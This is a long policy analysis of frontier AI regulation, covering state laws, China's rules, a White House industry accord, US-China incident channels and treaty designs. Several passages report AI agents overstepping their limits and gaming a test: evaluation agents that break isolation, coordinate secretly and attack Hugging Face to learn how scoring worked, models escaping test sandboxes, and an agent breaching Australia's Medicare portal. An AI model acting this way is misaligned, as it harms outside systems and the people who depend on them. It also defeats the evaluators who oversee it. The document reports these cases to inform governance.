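**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model before releasing it, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. But it does not require an outside audit or let an agency block a model, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

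SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could therefore have an alarming failure and no clear duty to report it.

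**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office could build expertise that California's emergency services may lack.

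**China** requires approval earlier than any of these. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under the national standard, companies should test these services on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of which concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is not binding. Chinese regulators can therefore already keep a model from the public, but they have mostly used this power against risks other than the ones that worry Amodei.

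In the United States the national measure is the voluntary **White House Accord on Super Intelligence**, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page document with the president on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of protection:

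1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above.

The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

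Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance also praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. The accord's structure is familiar from banking and could work well inside a conscientious company. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and no public body can punish it for ignoring the findings. The government is not disinterested either. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates, is also the Pentagon's technology chief and in that role helps decide which of these companies' models the military buys.

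| Measure | Status | Outside testing | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Expected under the voluntary code; the Commission can also run tests | European Commission, for models on the EU market |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Not required, but companies must disclose outsiders' role | No agency |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | Not required | No agency |
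| Chinese measures | In force | Assessment before public launch | Chinese regulators, for public services |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Auditor the company hires | The company |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Agency or licensed third party, plus embedded evaluators | Government, including during training |

The next Congress may be more willing to legislate. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, promised to make AI a top priority. But Trump could veto a bill, and Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that an override was possible but unlikely. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the outline has been poorly received outside Anthropic. For at least the next two years, new American rules may well come mainly from the states, although Trump has signed an executive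 order meant to curb their AI laws.

### What outside scrutiny has found

The case for outside reviewers assumes that they learn things a company would miss or leave out. Two episodes from 2026 provide some evidence.

Anthropic published a report arguing that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody intended. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined this argument in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

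Why the risk is low matters a great deal for regulation, because it may stay low as models improve if safeguards are the reason, but could rise with the next model if the reason is limited capability. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the published report could not have discovered this, which supports giving reviewers access to confidential material. However, Anthropic chose to give METR access. A company with more to hide could refuse, and METR could not have stopped a model even if it had disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

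The second episode began in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers, so better protection for the answers would not have removed it.

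OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. These cases are an argument against rules that apply only when a company sells a model, because the OpenAI agents did their damage during an evaluation, when a company is supposed to find out whether a model is dangerous.

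METR arrived after the attack, so its work shows that outsiders can help explain an incident, but not that they would have prevented it. An evaluator already inside OpenAI might have noticed that the agents were not properly isolated. But the company's own staff could also have noticed, and an outsider with dozens of experiments to watch might have missed it too.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, claiming that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case will test how well liability works for AI agents. OpenAI did not instruct the agents to attack, so the outcome may depend largely on what it should have expected them to do. The suit could force OpenAI to produce internal records that voluntary reviewers can't access. But it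 came four months after the break-in, and a final judgment could take years, during which the company may train several new generations of models.

### Who would benefit from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and smaller ones cannot. A fixed cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $40 million.

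A threshold can solve most of this problem. The heaviest duties in SB 53 do not apply to the company with $40 million in revenue, or to most businesses that adapt a small model for their own use, so Sacks's objection is much stronger against a law that covers every model than against one limited to frontier developers. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that exempts small developers will miss some of these models, but removing the exemption would burden the startups Sacks has in mind.

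Some critics worry more about who writes the rules than about startups. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that big business does not need to capture these regulations because it originated them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when it proposed slowing it. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) calls for regulation that is not designed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

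Outside testing may be a good idea whatever Amodei's motives are, and he warns in his own essay against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. Still, companies know the technology best, which gives them an advantage in drafting rules. They could propose tests that their own models pass, or a size threshold just low enough to cover a rival's model. The best protection is government staff who understand the subject and do not expect to work for one of the companies soon.

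### Whether governments are up to it

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time. If it did not, the rule could make matters worse, because the public might assume that a model released after a missed deadline had been officially approved.

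One reply is that government would have only a handful of companies to oversee. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough that a government-run system might be faster to set up than a new industry of private assessors. Britain's institute has also recruited researchers from leading AI companies. Doubling CAISI's budget would cost less than many individual weapons. Pay remains a problem, because few public bodies can match what these companies offer.

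Legislatures are also slow, as Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A sensible law would therefore leave technical details to an agency that can revise them every few months. But this gives the agency a lot of power, which a government might misuse to punish a company. The Californian court found that the Trump administration had misused its power to punish Anthropic. Under the outline, the same administration could stop Anthropic from training a model.

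The outline calls for a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This would require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. Even then, judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, as the appeals court in Washington did in September. But the government has power over AI companies even without such a process, as the export controls on two of Anthropic's models showed. A statute could at least require the administration to give reasons that a court can review.

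### Whether safety research speeds up AI

Publicly funded safety research could also make AI advance faster. Methods that make a model more reliable also make it more useful, so more people buy it and the company can afford to train a larger one. Developers may even use a better test of dangerous abilities to decide what their next model should learn.

This is a serious objection to funding alignment research without considering its other effects. It is much weaker against other work on the list, such as protecting model weights from theft, monitoring agents for misbehaviour or explaining accidents. Funders can favour projects they expect to reduce risk more than they add capability, although nobody can predict this reliably, and they can ask researchers to share the most sensitive results only with regulators and developers. A speed limit would also help, because a company that had to wait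 before using its newest model in research would gain less from a faster method.

### Whether developers would leave

The concern that strict rules in one country might push development into another is easiest to answer when the rules depend on where a company sells. A developer that moved its laboratory from Paris to Dubai would still have to obey the AI Act if it wanted European customers.

Rules on training are easier to avoid, because a company can build a data centre almost anywhere it can get enough electricity and chips. American law could partly prevent this by covering American companies wherever they train. Moving abroad would also be expensive, because a frontier developer needs large data centres, specialised staff and investors, and many of these are already in the United States.

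Foreign companies that never depended on American investors or customers are a bigger problem. Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, better protection for model weights, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If the lead is large, American companies could wait 90 days before using a new model in research and still be ahead, but the same wait would use up a much larger share of their lead if Chinese developers were only a few months behind. The outline's supporters also look beyond American law, and the plan Amodei published in September called for the United States to seek to coordinate with China on AI safety.

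## The case for voluntary cooperation between states

Coordination with China can start without a treaty. Governments that refuse any limit on their own AI developers can still compare safety tests, agree on what the evidence shows, and warn each other when something goes wrong.

The case for voluntary cooperation between states starts with the dangers they share. A terrorist who used AI to make a pathogen would threaten Chinese and American cities alike, and an AI agent that escaped its developer's control could do damage anywhere with an internet connection. A state gives up little by helping a rival avoid such accidents. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, argues that nothing can replace direct talks between the American and Chinese governments, even if they start small.

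States also have a practical reason to talk before they negotiate a treaty. A treaty limiting dangerous models would need an agreed definition of "dangerous", a test that both sides trust, and officials who understand the results. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, therefore wanted the two leaders to work towards a common understanding of AI rather than negotiate specific outcomes. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests a working group that starts with information sharing that requires little from either side and builds up to real technical and political cooperation.

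Supporters disagree about where the talks should lead. Some hope they will eventually produce limits. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, supports a dialogue only if it never becomes a formal agreement.

### Comparing safety tests

The main forum for shared testing began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission.

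In a joint exercise, several institutes run the same test on the same model and work out why their scores differ. A pilot in 2024 used a version of Meta's Llama. The second exercise, in 2025, tested whether two models still refused harmful requests in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards worked somewhat less well outside English, and the software that graded the answers made enough mistakes that people had to check its grades. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, for fraud, hacking ability and leaks of private data.

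These exercises have mostly taught the institutes about testing itself, which any agreement would depend on. Suppose two countries agree to block models that can complete a certain hacking task more than half the time. A model succeeds in one attempt out of ten. If the testers allow one attempt, it scores 10%. If they allow ten independent attempts and count any success, it scores:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

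One country would approve the model and the other would block it, though both had tested honestly.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The new name fairly describes the work, and it probably makes membership easier for the Trump administration to accept. But no member has to test a particular model or act on a bad result.

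Governments can test many Chinese models without China's help, because anyone can download them. The American institute, CAISI, tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and concluded that they lagged behind American ones and were easier to hijack. Even if those findings were right, Chinese officials are unlikely to trust a rival government's verdict on their companies' products. Testing methods are easier to share than results, because two governments could agree on how to check whether a model helps with nerve agents without revealing how their own models scored.

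### Agreeing on the evidence

The International AI Safety Report is the most developed attempt at a shared account of AI's risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. It reviews what general-purpose models can do, how they might cause harm and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. The second edition, published in February 2026, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

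The UN General Assembly created two more bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and write a yearly report. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings, with sessions in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Dialogue's co-chairs write a non-binding summary. The mandate of both bodies covers only non-military AI, so neither can help much with systems like Maven.

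Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Bengio has also co-chaired the UN panel. This overlap should keep the two reports consistent, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than if different people had led them.

Governments have also held four general AI summits.

| Summit | Support | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | A declaration on frontier risks, and a commission for Bengio's report |
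| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China | A plan for the network of institutes; 16 companies promised safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China; the United States and Britain declined | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | A voluntary declaration, largely about access, skills and growth |

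The New Delhi text won far more signatures than the Bletchley one but contained much less about dangerous models. The summits on military AI, by contrast, lost the support of the United States and China as their texts became more detailed. Both series suggest that a voluntary text is rarely both specific and supported by every major power.

Governments also disagree about what cooperation is for. When the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A global alert system and ways to verify commitments would follow. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting. Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as criticism of American chip export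 controls or of rules that would favour a few top models.

Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than let a few American companies dominate. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, gave the Council a practical argument for openness. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, safeguards on closed American models prevented his staff from using those models for defence, so they used an open Chinese model.

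### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The last official US-China dialogue on AI before 2026 took place in May 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing. R Street complains that China sent diplomats without technical expertise to the Biden-era talks, which limited what the two sides could discuss.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. They signed nothing on guardrails, as Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Fudan CGAIG (2026), a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, was more positive and said the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. Specialists who discussed the visit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw an "uncertain promise" in the new channels.

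Each side had reasons to be suspicious. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators expected tighter controls to follow and thought the Americans wanted to talk because they feared China was gaining an advantage. A dialogue can serve both safety and intelligence gathering, but the intelligence gathering gives each government a reason to reveal very little.

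The first session took place in New York in September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, and the Americans proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of wider trade consultations.

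In public, Trump sounded much less interested. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain "always under human control".

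The United States and China nevertheless reached an agreement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council confirmed both. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI", although the White House had said that both sides agreed to use Trump's term. The difference is trivial, but it meant that the two governments were describing their agreement differently within a day.

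China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that found no major breakthroughs. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

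Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at a regional summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches. Bessent gave his account of an understanding on military decisions a day later. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the leaders to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami, which AsiaOne dates to mid-December.

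### What the dialogue covers and who runs it

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This agenda includes no limit on what either country may build.

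The Treasury leads the AI talks for the United States. R Street objected in May that the department "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety", and feared that finance officials would negotiate binding commitments because these look good at a summit. Still, Bessent already meets He regularly and can speak for the president, which a technical agency like CAISI could not do. But if the AI talks depend on the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could end both.

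One solution would be to keep senior officials in charge and have specialists work under them. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a small coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity experts, on both the military and civilian sides. Participants would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for warnings, and review incidents. They model the dialogue on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea.

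The two governments have published no threshold for using the channel. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress had urged them in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to find a way to define urgent safety concerns.

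### What a warning would need

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached the data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September. Information Age reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The case shows how much states have to settle for a channel between them to work.

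**The trigger.** A rule based on damage would have missed this case. The International Health Regulations, which govern warnings about disease outbreaks, offer a better model. A government asks whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, it must notify the World Health Organization. An AI version might ask whether:

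- an agent acted without authorisation
- it entered a system in another country
- it reached an essential service or sensitive data
- it, or another copy of the model, could do the same again

The Medicare breach meets at least the first two conditions, so it would have required a warning even though it did little harm. However, with a low threshold, officials might receive so many alerts that they stop reading them carefully.

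The developer normally learns of an incident first, and its government can't warn other states until it knows too. California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach, because it covers a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. Voluntary sharing between states may therefore require mandatory reporting by companies to governments. The delay was not due to the lack of a way to communicate, since Australia and the United States are close allies that share intelligence and both belong to the network of institutes.

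The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the health regulations give governments 24 hours to report an outbreak after assessing it. Under a rule that combined the two deadlines, a warning would have reached Canberra in about six days, but it took at least two months.

The first message should contain what the victim needs to protect itself: which system the agent entered and when, how it got in, what data it reached, whether the developer has stopped it, and what traces to look for in the logs. An explanation of the cause can come later. None of this requires the developer to reveal how its model works, but the method of entry could help other attackers until the victim has fixed the weakness, so few people should see the message.

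The Australians would acknowledge the warning, search their own records and send questions. The Americans would then supply a fuller report, perhaps within 30 days, and specialists from both countries would review what happened. They might check whether the agent copied any data and whether the developer's fix would stop the next model from behaving the same way.

The US-China channel would not have covered this breach because Australia is not part of it. But if the agent had entered a hospital network in Shanghai, Chinese analysts would have seen an intrusion from American computers and might well have blamed American intelligence. A warning within hours could prevent retaliation for an attack that nobody ordered, provided the Chinese government believed the warning. A spy agency could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate operation as an accident, so the later review, which gives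 the recipient evidence to check, matters as much as the warning.

### Whether talks without duties change anything

Critics can point to a poor record. Two years of silence followed the 2024 dialogue, and the May summit produced a promise to talk again. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Talks could also do harm if they reduce public pressure for laws, and Trump can now cite a dialogue as action on AI safety while he rejects new guardrails.

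Channels can also fail when states most need them. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended the maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren use as their model, and the talks did not resume until 2024. A government that cuts contact to show anger will probably cut off an AI channel as well.

The Cold War offers a precedent for voluntary cooperation. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader could take half a day to reach Washington and be translated. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the following June. Neither was obliged to use it, but both did during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American planes heading towards the ship were only going to help. In *The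 U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) argued that Washington and Beijing should learn from such history.

American and Soviet warships had harassed each other for years, sometimes colliding, before the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. The agreement prohibited mock attacks on the other side's ships, set signals for close manoeuvres and required regular reviews by naval officers. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the agreement survived when relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. It had no inspectors and did not limit the size of either navy.

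This is good evidence for a well-designed incident channel but much weaker evidence for dialogue in general. The naval agreement contained duties, though nobody could enforce them, and the officers who negotiated it knew exactly which manoeuvres they wanted to stop. The US-China statements on AI do not yet contain anything that specific.

The history also does not prove that talking leads to arms control. The hotline came two months before the treaty that banned most nuclear tests and nine years before the first limits on long-range missiles, but fear after the Cuban crisis motivated both the hotline and the test ban. R Street concludes that the hotline was valuable for communicating in a crisis, not for producing treaties.

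*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) emphasizes practice before an emergency. The two governments could start by naming the officials who answer the line, agreeing on a few examples of reportable incidents, and rehearsing a warning about an invented incident. This would cost almost nothing and would not slow either country's developers. If the governments cannot manage even this, they are unlikely to agree on which models to limit.

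## The case for a binding international agreement on frontier AI

Supporters of a binding agreement want each government to accept limits on the frontier AI it can build, provided the others do too. They argue that a treaty is needed because frontier AI could do irreversible harm anywhere in the world, no developer can yet show that its safeguards are adequate, and no state will stop development on its own.

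### The argument and the main objections

Supporters of a binding agreement fear irreversible harm, which sets their case apart from the ordinary case for regulation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological attacks and wars. They worry mainly about permanently losing control to a superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Staying out of the race would not protect a country from that. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely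 bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform people at everything.

These are opinions about something nobody has observed, and the other 62% gave lower odds. Stopping would also lead to deaths if it delayed new medicines. A 5% chance of extinction would still justify very large sacrifices, but a halt that might last decades is only worth it if it would reduce the danger. Some critics would rather build defences, as societies do against most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues reply that attack will sometimes be far cheaper than defence, as it may be with engineered pathogens.

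The developers themselves provide the best evidence that their safeguards fall short. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that alignment and monitoring were too far behind for laboratories to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (Mink, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged limits to what it knows how to do safely with AI that helps build its own successors.

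The main objection is that a lack of proof that AI is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous. METR, which found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, still judged the current risk to be low. AI systems might also soon do much of the alignment research, in which case a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones may already be dangerous. That is a good reason not to rely on automated research, but it doesn't show that the halt must be long. Scher and colleagues accept that even five years might reduce the risk substantially.

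Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which all the companies might be better off if everyone slowed down, but any one that slows alone falls behind. States could face a similar problem. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

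Companies and states do sometimes stop without an agreement, but neither of the following cases suggests that a government would give up, by itself and for years, a technology it considers decisive. OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped a test environment, it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". It still released GPT-6.2 in November. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the treaty that banned such weapons, but his advisers saw little military use for them.

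Even if all of this is right, a treaty could fail to help. An agreement that only cautious states joined would give the others the lead, and one that states broke in secret might be worse than none. A treaty would also be hard to conclude. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and Trump has rejected global control of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet, but they want a text ready in case a crisis changes that.

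### Designs for an agreement

Scher and colleagues propose capping the compute that developers use for training. Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, instead propose that an international body certify national regulators. Other proposals would create a shared institution, some modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and others on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Aguirre (2023) outlines an agency like the IAEA in *Keep the Future Human*.

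| Design | What it limits | Who decides | What joining brings | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap (Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs, unmonitored groups of chips, some AI research | A council that starts with the United States and China | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
| Certified regulators (Trager and colleagues) | Civilian AI that falls short of international standards | An international organisation that audits states | Trade with other certified states | Loss of the certificate, import bans, perhaps no chips |
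| Joint laboratory (CERN model) | In strict versions, frontier work anywhere else | The member states | A share in the research and the models | Loss of access |
| International agency (Aguirre) | Compute for training and running AI | The agency, in discussion with members | Advanced chips and technical support | Penalties under members' own laws; states outside lose chips |

### A cap on training compute

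The MIRI draft would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the level in California's SB 53. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would ban another training run of that size. People could keep using existing models.

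Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and medium-sized companies as well as the big developers.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods have cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. With only a compute cap, models would keep improving without exceeding it. Aguirre addresses the same problem by letting the agency lower the cap over time, but eventually an ordinary computer might be powerful enough to exceed it. Scher and colleagues would exempt safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. They point out that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, and estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work they would ban.

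Research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the plan for a democracy to accept. Few people outside government do the work that nuclear secrecy rules cover, but machine learning is a huge civilian field, and a method that improves translation may also make a general model more capable. Officials would have to decide which research to restrict, and interview researchers to check which kind they were doing. The plan's supporters reply that a private company with the first superintelligence would threaten liberty more than these inspectors would, but that argument is persuasive only if one accepts that superintelligence is close.

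Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and states could escalate to other means of disrupting a dangerous project. This might stop a small country, but it would be much less effective against the United States or China, which would run the council and both have nuclear weapons. If either of them broke the agreement, the main penalty would be that the other resumed its own work.

The draft is also becoming outdated, because it is meant to stop development before AI can do much of the work of improving AI. Scher and colleagues warn that once such systems exist, an agreement must also control how people run them, which takes far more intrusive checks. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Coding is only part of research, but a cap on new training would achieve less today than when MIRI proposed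 it.

The MIRI group suggests that governments could adopt the plan in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits as support grows. Its conditions for ending the halt might include years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence.

Proposals for caps of this kind have circulated for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", which governments could build either by controlling who gets chips or by making large data centres unable to exceed a set amount of training without authorisation.

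### Certifying regulators

Trager and colleagues propose leaving the supervision of companies to national governments. An international organisation would set minimum standards, audit each state's regulator against them, and certify the states that pass. Certified states would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified states or whose supply chains used it. They could also refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified states.

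If a country let its developers release powerful models without testing, it would lose its certificate, and its carmakers could no longer sell cars with domestic driving software in Europe. Those carmakers would then have a strong reason to lobby for better regulation. Inspectors would not need to enter a company's data centre unless the national regulator was itself under suspicion.

Civil aviation already works roughly like this. A UN agency sets safety standards and audits governments, while individual states decide whose airlines may fly in. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator decided that its Mexican counterpart did not meet the standards. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023, when Mexico had fixed the problems.

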